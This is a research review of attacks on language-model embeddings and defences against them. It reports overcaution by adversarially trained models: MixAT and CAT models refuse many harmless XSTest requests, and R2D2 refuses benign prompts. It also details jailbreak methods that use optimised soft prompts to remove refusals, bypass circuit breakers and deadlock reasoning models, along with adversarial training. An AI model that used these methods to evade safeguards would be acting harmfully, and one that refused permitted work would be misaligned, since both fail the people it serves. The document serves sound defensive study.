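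| Cube of radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence and its altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box, shrunk to exclude the other class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify, but only 10 of the 11,209 new medical sentences fell inside one. Larger cubes contain many more sentences, but the verifier succeeds on very few of these cubes.

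The verifier proved a larger share of the boxes built from altered sentences than of the cubes. On the medical data, it proved ten times the share, even though the boxes had an average volume about 200 times that of the cubes of radius 0.05. The shape of the boxes must therefore matter as well as their size.

A more precise verifier, Marabou, proved 11.69% of the robot boxes and 61.57% of the medical ones. When Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on the most harmful points they could find inside the boxes, these figures rose to 45.12% and 82.24%. Adding altered sentences to the training data instead didn't help, as Marabou then proved 11.30% and 38.22%. Some of the remaining failures came from the verifier, since another program, α,β-CROWN, proved 88.41% of the medical boxes for the classifier trained on harmful points.

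The generalisability figures in the table need some caution because they count sentences in all the regions, including those the verifier failed to prove. For example, the large box around the robot questions contains 50.91% of the new sentences, but the verifier did not prove it.

The new sentences are also variations on the sentences at the centres of the boxes, and many come from the same rules that built the boxes. A nine-word question has only nine versions with one word missing, so some of the new sentences may be identical to the old ones. The test therefore provides little evidence of how often an independently written question would fall inside a box.

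In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues combined these rules with rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna and counted only sentences inside proved boxes. The best results were 21.65% for the robot questions and 70.6% for the medical queries. But they appear to have tested the boxes on the same sentences they used to build them, since they use one symbol for both sets.

The figures for the medical queries support this reading. The similarity filter kept 96.2% of the altered sentences, and Marabou proved 73.47% of the boxes built from them. If each proved box contained exactly the sentences used to build it, the result would be 0.962 × 73.47%, or 70.7%, which is almost the same as the reported 70.6%. The reported figure is therefore weak evidence about unseen paraphrases.

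### Boxes that contain the wrong meaning

A box can contain sentences with the wrong meaning even when the proof about it is correct. Vicuna rephrased one question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the new sentence's vector lies in a box covered by such a proof, the classifier is guaranteed to treat it as a question about the chatbot's identity.

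Casadio and colleagues asked two people to judge whether rewording had changed the correct label in 290 pairs of sentences. For Vicuna's versions of the robot questions, one judge thought the label still applied in 78% of cases and the other in 70%. For rule-based changes to the same questions, the figures were 88% and 85%. The judges often disagreed about individual sentences, partly because it is unclear which questions require disclosure.

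Casadio and colleagues also measured embedding error, the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class. They altered sentences from the other class and checked whether any landed in a proved box. None did for the medical queries, and the worst result for the robot questions was 3 boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09%. One of the wrong-class sentences that landed in a box was "You a chump", a shortened form of "Are you a chump?"

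The 3,400 boxes in this calculation seem to include unproved ones, because the number of errors changes with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same. The verifier proved 21.89% of them, about 744, so the error rate among proved boxes would be about 0.4%. That is still low, but the test can detect only errors involving the sentences the researchers tried.

How much an error matters depends on what the classifier is for. Casadio and colleagues propose using it to filter questions before they reach a chatbot, sending sensitive ones to a system with fixed answers. An unrelated sentence in a box of sensitive questions would then be sent to that system unnecessarily. If the boxes instead marked questions as safe, a dangerous question inside one would be provably classified as safe and reach the chatbot.

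### What later work has done with sentence vectors

The most direct continuation is a benchmark called safeNLP, which Casadio and colleagues contributed to an annual competition for neural network verifiers in 2024. It also appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its current form, which has 1,080 boxes in 30 dimensions, two small classifiers, and a limit of 20 seconds per box. The whole benchmark therefore takes at most six hours.

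A verifier earns points by proving that the classifier gives the right label throughout a box or by finding a vector in the box that the classifier mislabels. That vector may not correspond to any sentence. The competition therefore measures how well verifiers handle boxes that someone else has chosen, but doesn't test whether those boxes contain the paraphrases people would use.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) avoids continuous regions altogether. For each text, the user supplies one finite list of edits that preserve the meaning and another of edits that change it. The certificate compares the largest squared distance from the original in the first list, R²_inv, with the smallest in the second, R²_sig. If the gap

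Δ² = R²_sig − R²_inv

is positive, the encoder keeps every harmless edit closer to the original than any harmful one.

For example, suppose the harmless rewordings of "Take two tablets daily" lie at squared distances of up to 0.08 from it, while "Take ten tablets daily" lies at 0.06. The gap is −0.02, so the encoder fails on this sentence, placing a changed dose closer to the original than a harmless rewording. The method checks only real texts, so it uses no computation on vectors that no sentence produces, but its certificate doesn't cover paraphrases missing from the lists.

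## How are attacks on embeddings defined, and what have they shown?

An attacker can use optimisation to search a region for a single vector that gives a wrong result, whereas a verifier has to cover every vector in the region. The attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts some of its input vectors to minimise a loss that measures how far the output is from what the attacker wants.

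### The attack as an optimisation problem

With a chat model, the attacker usually chooses a target text, made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ, that the model should produce. The loss is

ℓ = −log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) − … − log p(yₘ),

where p(yₖ) is the probability that the model gives the k-th target token after the input and the earlier target tokens. Suppose the target has five tokens. If each has a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 23 and the model would produce the whole target once in ten billion attempts. If the attack raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.5 and the model produces the target 59% of the time.

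In jailbreak research, the target is usually an opening that agrees to the request, so the attacker doesn't need to know the answer in advance. A language model generates each token using its own earlier tokens as input, so once it has produced this opening, a full answer is more likely than a refusal.

Let e stand for the embeddings of the request. An attacker who perturbs the request solves

minimise ℓ(e + r) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε,

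and an attacker who appends new vectors v solves

minimise ℓ([e, v]),

where [e, v] is the request's embeddings followed by the new ones. An attack with a radius ε is bounded, and one without is unbounded. Appended vectors don't replace any word, so there is no obvious point from which to measure a radius.

Appending vectors also preserves the request, because it leaves the request's embeddings unchanged. A large enough change to those embeddings can turn it into a different request. In a left-to-right model, the appended vectors don't affect the hidden states at the request's positions either. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) append their vectors in *Soft Prompt Threats* for a related reason. In the preprint, Schwinn and colleagues explain that attacking the request's own embeddings risks overfitting, which could spoil the text after the opening.

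The standard method for a bounded attack is projected gradient descent. It takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the result back into the permitted region if the step has left it, and repeats:

r_new = Π(r − α∇ℓ(r)).

Here ∇ℓ(r) is the gradient of the loss, α sets the length of the step, and Π is the projection, which replaces any point outside the region with the nearest point inside it. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a step ends at (0.6, −0.8), which has an ℓ2 norm of 1. The projection halves this vector to (0.3, −0.4) if the limit is on the ℓ2 norm, but if the limit is on the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each entry to between −0.5 and 0.5, giving (0.5, −0.5). Without a limit, the projection changes nothing and the method is ordinary gradient descent. Many attacks, including the one by Schwinn and colleagues, use only the signs of the gradient's entries.

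An individual attack computes new vectors for each request. A universal attack looks for a single v that works for N requests at once, by minimising the average loss:

minimise (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ([eᵢ, v]).

Each request i has its own target. Researchers can then test v on requests that weren't used to optimise it, which isn't possible with an individual attack.

### Removing a model's refusals

In the 2023 attack on Llama 2, an agreeable opening counted as a success, even if the model then repeated itself. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues applied a stricter measure to more models. They took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set for chat models, and used its judge model to decide whether each answer was harmful. Their targets included Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also attacked two models that other researchers had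 trained with circuit breaking, a defence against attacks.

Individual attacks succeeded on every request for every model, and for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, while four attacks on text took at least 213 seconds. In the original evaluation of circuit breaking, nearly all attacks had success rates close to zero.

The 100% success rate depends partly on how Schwinn and colleagues counted successes. They checked the model's answer 20 times during each optimisation and recorded a success if any of the 20 answers was harmful. In the preprint, which used other requests and a simpler measure, they report that repeated checking raised one success rate from 68.5% to 100%. This way of counting suits an attacker who can choose the best of several answers, but it overstates how reliably a single vector works.

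Universal attacks give better evidence of a general effect on refusals. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one short sequence of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of these unseen requests for Llama 2, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the two circuit-breaking models.

Someone who has the model's parameters could instead fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations and reached a success rate of 88.8%. The universal attack matched this after 9 steps and reached 91.6% after 20. The preprint reports 93.6% for the attack and 88.8% for fine-tuning, with a quarter of the requests used for optimisation and the rest for testing. Both versions say the attack needs "significantly less memory" and give the figure 25%, which probably means a quarter of the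 memory but could mean a quarter less.

A gap of three to five points is too small to show that the attack is more effective than fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure is the same in both versions although the test requests differ, so it is unclear whether the researchers measured it again. The fine-tuning examples also came from a different dataset, while the universal vectors came from the same set of requests as the test. The difference in computation is more convincing, and the attack needs only requests and agreeable openings, not examples of harmful answers.

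The attacked models still produced fluent text. Schwinn and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well, and it was lower under attack for every model. Repetitive text is also predictable, so low perplexity alone doesn't establish quality. Toxicity scores from a separate classifier were significantly higher under attack for Llama 2 and Mistral, but not for Vicuna. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, and in one printed example the model answers a question about killing a neighbour with a guide to committing fraud.

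### Bounded attacks with predicted gradients

Most of the computation in an attack step is in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this pass by predicting the gradient as Ah + b, where h is a hidden state from an intermediate layer, and A and b come from a linear regression on prompts with known true gradients. The model doesn't have to run beyond that layer, which saves more time.

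Their attacks perturb the request itself, within a bound. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on HarmBench requests that it refused without an attack. The one-step attack uses the signs of the gradient, and the ten-step attack uses projected gradient descent.

| Attack | Gradient | Success rate | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Exact | 12.6% | 0.65 |
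| One step | Predicted | 6.8% | 4.11 |
| Ten steps | Exact | 35.6% | 0.18 |
| Ten steps | Predicted | 3.9% | 0.25 |

With one step, attacks using the predicted gradient find just over half as many successes as those using the exact gradient, but find them more than six times as fast. With ten steps, the exact gradient is far more successful, while the predicted one does no better than with one step. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that this is because the predicted gradient's errors accumulate.

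The method therefore suits uses such as training a model, which can require many adversarial examples, as long as it doesn't matter which requests they come from. It is a poor way to judge a model's robustness, because a low success rate may reflect poor gradient predictions rather than a robust model. On a second benchmark, using predicted gradients cut the success rate of the one-step attack on another Qwen model from 22% to 4%. The speeds also leave out the time spent fitting the regression. In one case, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the method saved that much time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks.

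Both studies tested attacks on Llama 2. The best bounded attack of Ciosek and colleagues succeeded on 49.3% of the requests the model refused, compared with 100% for the unbounded attack of Schwinn and colleagues. The radius can't fully explain this gap, since the studies also differ in their targets, their choice of requests and how often they checked for success.

### A vector that keeps a model from finishing

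An attack on embeddings can have goals other than producing a harmful answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes computing time. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single vector to stop such a model from reaching its answer.

They took worked answers to maths problems, found the punctuation marks that end a reasoning step, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a word of hesitation. They then optimised a single vector, placed in front of every problem, to raise that probability so that the model keeps reconsidering instead of concluding. The loss has no target text.

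Zhang and colleagues first fed the vector directly into R1-Llama, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, with 50 school maths problems. The model hit the limit of 4,000 tokens on all 50. Without the vector, it hit the limit on 2% of them and used 921 tokens on average. The vector increased the average time per problem from 26 to 103 seconds.

They then tested altered copies of four reasoning models, including R1-Llama, that already contained such a vector. All four ran to the limit on every problem in three sets of maths questions, and instructions to reason briefly made no difference. These tests assume an attacker who can distribute a modified model, rather than one who supplies vectors to an unmodified model.

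Because a model that runs to 4,000 tokens might still stop later, Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests on the altered models with a limit of 20,000 tokens and report a success rate close to 100%. When they optimised the vector on a single problem, the loss fell as intended, but the vector worked poorly on other problems. They used 20 problems for the main results.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

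Machine unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A model that no longer answers ordinary questions about that knowledge may still have it in its parameters. Schwinn and colleagues used adversarial embeddings to look for any remaining knowledge.

The researchers started with a version of Llama 2 that another group had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 55 questions about the books and, for the replies, agreeable openings that didn't contain the answers. They optimised vectors to make the model produce these openings, let it continue, and searched its output for the right names.

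In some tests they also read answers from the model's intermediate layers. The model's final step, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, can be applied after any layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 candidate answers. The table shows the share of questions with at least one correct answer. The figure for the final layer alone comes from the preprint by Schwinn and colleagues.

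| Model and method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, universal attack, final layer | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, universal attack, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack combined with random sampling | 38.2% |

The attack's best result is close to the original model's, but the attack had more attempts. The original model had one per question, while the attack had 20 according to the main text and 100 according to the appendix, and its best result also draws on every layer. A fairer comparison is with random sampling, in which the model picks among several likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one. Sampling alone recovered 27.8%, more than the attack recovered from the final layer. Even without an adversarial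 embedding, then, sampling shows that the unlearning clearly left much of the knowledge in place.

Using 20 appended vectors instead of one lowered the universal result from 30.9% to 25.5%. Vectors that had moved far from their starting point were also associated with less fluent text and fewer correct answers. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a search with more freedom finds vectors that produce the opening and little else.

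Their other test used TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They trained Llama 2 on TOFU and then made the model unlearn 1% of that data, using two methods. They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 when attacked.

### Could the vector contain the answer?

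An attack that uses an unbounded vector might put the answer into the model rather than extract it, because the vector can hold far more information than the answer requires. A token embedding in Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each, while a character's name needs perhaps a hundred bits.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that optimised vectors can make a model produce answers it never learned. They optimised vectors to produce the exact answers to TOFU questions and counted how many vectors each answer needed. Llama 2 needed 2.95 on average after training on TOFU and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning. A copy that had never been trained on TOFU needed 3.07. The counts varied widely between questions, and no difference between the averages was statistically significant.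 Since the untrained copy can't have known the answers, how easily an attack produces them doesn't show what a model has forgotten.

They also optimised vectors to produce strings of random characters, which a model could not have memorised or predicted. One vector was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for 400. A string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 983 bits, well below the capacity of one vector. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a few input vectors. An attack that trains vectors to produce one answer is an extreme case of prompt tuning.

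This doesn't refute the Harry Potter experiment, because Schwinn and colleagues never included the answers in the loss. Optimising for an opening such as "Yes, Harry's godfather is" provides no information about the godfather's name, so the name has to come from the model. The opening can still provide other hints, namely that the question is about Harry Potter and that a confident answer should follow.

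Schwinn and colleagues also optimised a universal vector on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions and tested it on the rest. The model answered 28.6% of the held-out questions, which they describe as similar to the 30.9% on questions used in the optimisation. A vector that stored answers to the questions it was optimised on wouldn't help with others.

That figure is the best of 12 settings, which differed in the number of vectors, the layers they read and the share of questions used for optimisation. The other 11 gave between 7.1% and 23.8%. The best result is 12 of 42 questions, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 44%, even before allowing for the choice among settings. The held-out test supports the claim that the model still contained some answers, but it gives only a rough idea of how many. Random sampling without any vector found about as many.

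On TOFU, universal vectors scored between 0.46 and 0.52 on held-out questions, close to their scores on the questions used to optimize them. Schwinn and colleagues didn't attack a model that had never been trained on TOFU, so some of the improvement may come from answers with the right sentence structure but the wrong facts. Running the same attack on a copy without that training, still leaving the answers out of the loss, would separate this effect from recovered facts.

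Schwinn and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on text that nobody had tried to remove from the model. They optimised a universal vector to help Llama 3 continue sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then tested it on 100 other sentences. The ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. This is weak evidence of memorised text, since a vector that made the model imitate the book's style would also raise the score.

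### Why the vectors rarely survive as text

An attacker who can only enter text has to replace each optimised vector with a real token, usually the nearest one. Schwinn and colleagues found that this replacement made their attack ineffective. Suppose an attack works only for vectors within 0.05 of the optimised vector, but the nearest token's embedding is 0.3 away. Replacing the vector with that embedding moves the input far outside that range. If the perturbation is bounded and small, the nearest token is often still the original one, so the replacement undoes the attack.

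Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on their deadlock attack. They optimised two vectors, e₁ and e₂, from different random starting points and evaluated the points on the line between them,

e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂,

as α goes from 0 to 1. The loss was low at both ends and stayed fairly low nearby, so the attack tolerated small errors. They then replaced each point on the line with its nearest token embedding. The loss rose sharply and remained high along the whole line, including at the two ends, where the attack had worked before.

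Zhang and colleagues tried to make the vector tolerate larger errors by adding random noise at every step of the optimisation. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per entry, ten times that of the entries in the model's embedding matrix. The optimisation still found vectors that worked under this noise, but none of them worked after discretisation.

The reason may be that nothing limited the length of the vector. A search can reduce the effect of noise by lengthening the vector, but this moves it further from every token. Random noise also mostly misses the directions that affect the loss, whereas discretisation, which moves the vector to the nearest token, may remove exactly the part that matters.

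Zhang and colleagues also replaced the vector with its nearest token at regular intervals during the optimisation and continued from there. The loss came back down after each replacement but jumped again at the next, and the jumps did not get smaller. Changing the distance measure made no difference.

Some attacks still work after their vectors are converted to tokens. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) ran the attack of Schwinn and colleagues on five models and discretised the results. The success rate was 5% for Llama 2 and between 13% and 24.5% for the other four. The Llama 2 figure may not reflect the attack, since Ciosek and colleagues found that a string of random tokens succeeded on 8.1% of HarmBench requests with the same model, though they used a different judge. With a modified search, Jacob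 Chacko and colleagues reached between 31.5% and 60.5% after discretisation. The gap between vectors and tokens therefore limits the usual search, but other searches can do better.

An attacker can also obtain jailbreaks in ordinary text without discretising embeddings. Schwinn and colleagues used a universal attack to remove Llama 2's refusals, then asked the attacked model to write jailbreaks in ordinary language. With 200 attempts per request, these jailbreaks reached a success rate of 43.6%. Without the attack, Llama 2 generally refused to write jailbreaks.

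## Does training on perturbed embeddings protect a model from hostile text?

An attack on embeddings takes about a second per request, while an attack on text takes minutes. Embedding attacks are therefore fast enough to use during training, which requires a new attack for every harmful example the model sees. Developers find the perturbation that does the most damage, train the model to give the right answer anyway, and repeat. But most attackers can only type text, and the perturbed vectors almost never match any text, so it isn't obvious that this training protects against text attacks.

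### From accuracy to safety

Miyato and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed word vectors in 2016 to improve accuracy on ordinary text. The exact position of a word's vector is partly an accident of training, so a classifier that depends on it less may do better on new text. Later methods for models such as BERT, including the well-known SMART and FreeLB, mostly had the same aim. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), SMART uses attacks to make a model respond smoothly to changes in its embeddings, and FreeLB uses them to make its output stay the same.

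A classifier under attack only has to keep the same label, while a chat model has to refuse a harmful request however the attacker presents it and still answer everything else.

### The training objective for chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Each harmful request in the training data comes with a safe reply, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful reply. Let e stand for the request's token embeddings and δ for the perturbation. For each request, the attack looks for the δ that maximises

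log p(harmful reply | e + δ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i.

This is a bounded attack like those in the previous section, and ten gradient steps approximate its solution. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the sum of two averages:

- over harmful requests, −log p(safe reply | e + δ) + log p(harmful reply | e + δ);
- over ordinary conversations, −log p(good reply | e).

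The first average is the safety loss. If the safe reply has a probability of 0.02 under attack and the harmful one 0.5, the safety loss is 3.9 − 0.7 = 3.2. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001, the loss falls to 0.1 − 6.9 = −6.8. It could keep falling without limit, because each tenfold cut in the harmful reply's probability lowers it by another 2.3. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for each of the two terms, so that pushing a term past its cut-off lowers the loss by almost nothing.

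The second average is the utility loss, which is lower when the model replies well to ordinary requests. Without it, the model could minimise the safety loss by refusing every request.

A variant called CAPO does without the ordinary conversations. It uses the original model, with probabilities p₀, as a reference:

h = log [p(safe | e + δ) / p₀(safe | e)] − log [p(harmful | e + δ) / p₀(harmful | e)].

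The number h measures how far training has shifted the balance from the harmful reply to the safe one. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means the ratio of safe to harmful probability should be e², or about 7.4, times its value in the original model without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss, which discourages further drift from the original model.

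The main attraction of training on perturbed embeddings, as CAT does, is that it takes less computation than training on text attacks. R2D2, an earlier method introduced with HarmBench, trains on suffixes found by the text attack GCG. It needs about 128 times as many passes through the network as CAT to produce one adversarial example, and 299 times as many for the whole training.

The training region is small. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. If the embeddings of two unrelated tokens are roughly at right angles, the distance between them is about 1.4 times that average length, far more than ε. The region also contains only sequences with as many tokens as the original request, whereas GCG appends tokens. If CAT protects a model against a suffix, the model has generalised to inputs well outside the region it trained on.

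Xhonneux and colleagues report that training on perturbed embeddings does protect models from hostile text. They used two methods to train five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tested them with GCG and two attacks that produce more natural prompts. Both training methods made the models substantially more robust, and in the best cases no attack worked.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in how earlier researchers had measured usefulness. Chat models use a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Earlier tests included the template for harmful requests but left it out for ordinary questions, although real chatbots don't switch it on and off. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench, such as asking for a story, and gave them to the models with the template. The model trained with R2D2 often refused them.

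### Perturbing the hidden states instead

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network, to the hidden states, where one small shift can have the effect of changing several words. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split a model into two parts. The first part, f, turns the text x into hidden states, and the second, g, turns those into a reply. The loss for a desired reply y is then

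ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y),

with an ℓ2 limit on δ. As in CAT, the attack finds δ by gradient steps and aims at a particular harmful reply, while the training data pair it with a harmless one. An earlier version, from a team that included two of the same researchers, had no such target and only tried to make the correct output less likely.

### Adding real rewordings

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested both kinds of training against a wider range of attacks and found that both left large gaps. Their own method first replaces a harmful request with a persuasive rewording written by a language model, then perturbs the rewording's embeddings. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, the training region is

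{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε}.

This gives many small balls, each centred on a real hostile text, instead of one ball around the plain request. Half of the training batches use these rewordings, and the other half use the plain requests, as CAT does.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. In the third column, a request counts as a success for the attacker if any of the tests got the model to comply, including asking directly. The last column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to identify models that refuse too often.

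| Training | GCG succeeded | PAIR succeeded | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Latent, retrained | 17.5% | 37.5% | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| Rewordings without perturbation | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
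| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

CAT cut GCG's success rate to a sixth of its original level but made no difference to PAIR's. GCG adds a suffix but leaves the harmful request in the prompt word for word, and CAT trains the model to refuse that exact request when its embeddings are slightly perturbed. PAIR rewrites the request, which removes those words. Training on rewordings alone helped against PAIR but not GCG.

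Combining the two removed most of the weakness, and how they are combined may matter too. When the researchers trained on rewordings and perturbations separately, without perturbing the rewordings, at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests instead of 25%. The test had only 40 requests, though, so the difference is five requests. Preparing all the attacks in advance on the original model was clearly worse, at 52.5%, because the attacks were not updated as the model changed.

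The results for latent training are hard to interpret. Dékány and colleagues couldn't match the released Llama 3 model by running the public code. They also retrained two versions of Zephyr-7B, an older open-weight model. At least one attack succeeded on 97.5% of requests for one version and on 52.5% for the other, but the more robust version's score on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. They say latent training was difficult to tune because small gains in robustness came with large losses in usefulness.

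MixAT also makes models less useful. Its Llama 3 model refused 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest, more than the CAT model did. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models refused 60% and 53%, and the Zephyr model refused 26%. Dékány and colleagues describe the models' usefulness as high, and scores on science and general knowledge tests stayed close to those of the original models. But those tests are multiple choice, and researchers usually score them by which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can do well on them even if it refuses ordinary requests in conversation.

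Robustness and refusals seem to rise together. MixAT keeps the model's original parameters fixed and learns a correction that is added to them. Dékány and colleagues multiplied this correction by factors from 0 to 1.5 without further training. Attacks succeeded less often as the factor grew, but above 1 the models lost much of their usefulness because they refused too often. Between 0.5 and 1, the models kept most of the protection and lost little usefulness on the researchers' measures.

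All these methods cost much less than R2D2, at least for models of this size. For Zephyr-7B, Dékány and colleagues estimate about $192 for R2D2, $20 for CAT, $8 for latent training and $11 for MixAT. MixAT costs less than CAT only because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760, since each step takes about 48 seconds on the same hardware, compared with 32 for CAT. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples raises MixAT's cost to about $80.

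### A theory for a linear model

These experiments show that training on perturbed embeddings can help against hostile text, but they don't explain why. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers the first theoretical explanation, using a model simple enough to solve analytically.

In their setting, a prompt consists of N worked examples and a question. Each example is a vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where the weights w change from one prompt to the next. The model must infer the rule from the examples and predict the label of a new vector. The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer that omits the exponentials of ordinary attention. An embedding matrix W turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ before that layer.

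During training, an attacker adds a vector of length at most ε to each example's embedding. During testing, another attacker adds vectors of length at most ρ to the last M examples before the embedding step, which stands in for a hostile suffix. The two attacks are related because an input change of length ρ moves the embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value of the embedding matrix W. The singular values σᵢ measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions.

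The risk is half the expected squared error under the second attack. Fu and Wang prove that it is at most

C₁ · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C₂,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value, d is the number of entries in an embedding, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ε. A larger training radius increases the denominator and lowers the bound. The bound is also lower when the large singular values are not too large and the small ones not too small.

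The theorem gives an upper limit on the risk, and that limit can fall while the risk itself stays the same or rises. It therefore supports much less than Fu and Wang's conclusion that it "clearly explains" why CAT works.

The constant C₂ makes the bound weak. In the proof, C₂ equals the average squared label. A model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has a risk of half the average squared label, so the bound is always at least twice that model's risk.

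A small case shows what a larger ε does. Suppose the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, W is a single number s, and the prompt contains very many examples. Without a test-time attack, Fu and Wang's solution then predicts k times the correct answer, where

k = s² / (s² + ε²).

With s = 1, the prediction is exact when ε = 0, half the correct value when ε = 1, and a tenth of it when ε = 3. The effect of a hostile suffix shrinks by the same factor k. Like a chat model that refuses every request, the model becomes harder to manipulate because it responds less to everything in the prompt, including the legitimate examples.

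In this case, if s grows to 10 while ε stays at 3, k rises to 0.92 and the attacker regains most of the lost influence. Miyato and colleagues had to rescale their embeddings to prevent this growth. The theorem allows it, because the singular values in the bound are those of W after training, and they may depend on ε. The derivation also treats a term that contains W as a constant, so it finds the best attention weights for a given embedding matrix, but training could still lower the loss by changing the matrix.

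The proof also replaces the training objective, which is hard to solve exactly, with a simpler upper bound. No part of the model is discrete and its inputs are normally distributed random vectors, so the theorem does not account for the gap between an optimised vector and the nearest token, which made most embedding attacks fail when converted to text.

### What six chat models gained and lost

Fu and Wang used their bound to design an addition to CAT. They add to the training loss

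β · [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²],

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the model's embedding matrix. This term, a regulariser, pulls the singular values towards each other.

They tested six chat models with six attacks, four that append tokens and two that change the whole prompt. They used 100 harmful requests, gave each hostile prompt to the model five times, and averaged the results. To measure usefulness, they had a larger model compare each tested model's answers to ordinary instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers. The win rate is how often the tested model won, so 50% means the two are equally good. The table shows the results for GCG and the win rates.

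| Model | GCG success: original | CAT | CAT with regulariser | Win rate: original | CAT | CAT with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
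| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT made GCG less successful on every model, but it also lowered every model's win rate, by 14 to 75 percentage points. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from about 90% to below 20%. These drops came after only 60 training steps, with eight harmful requests per step, and with looser cut-offs than Xhonneux and colleagues had used. With the original cut-offs, Vicuna's win rate was even lower, at 23.6%, but Llama-3.1-8B's was somewhat higher, at 52.5%.

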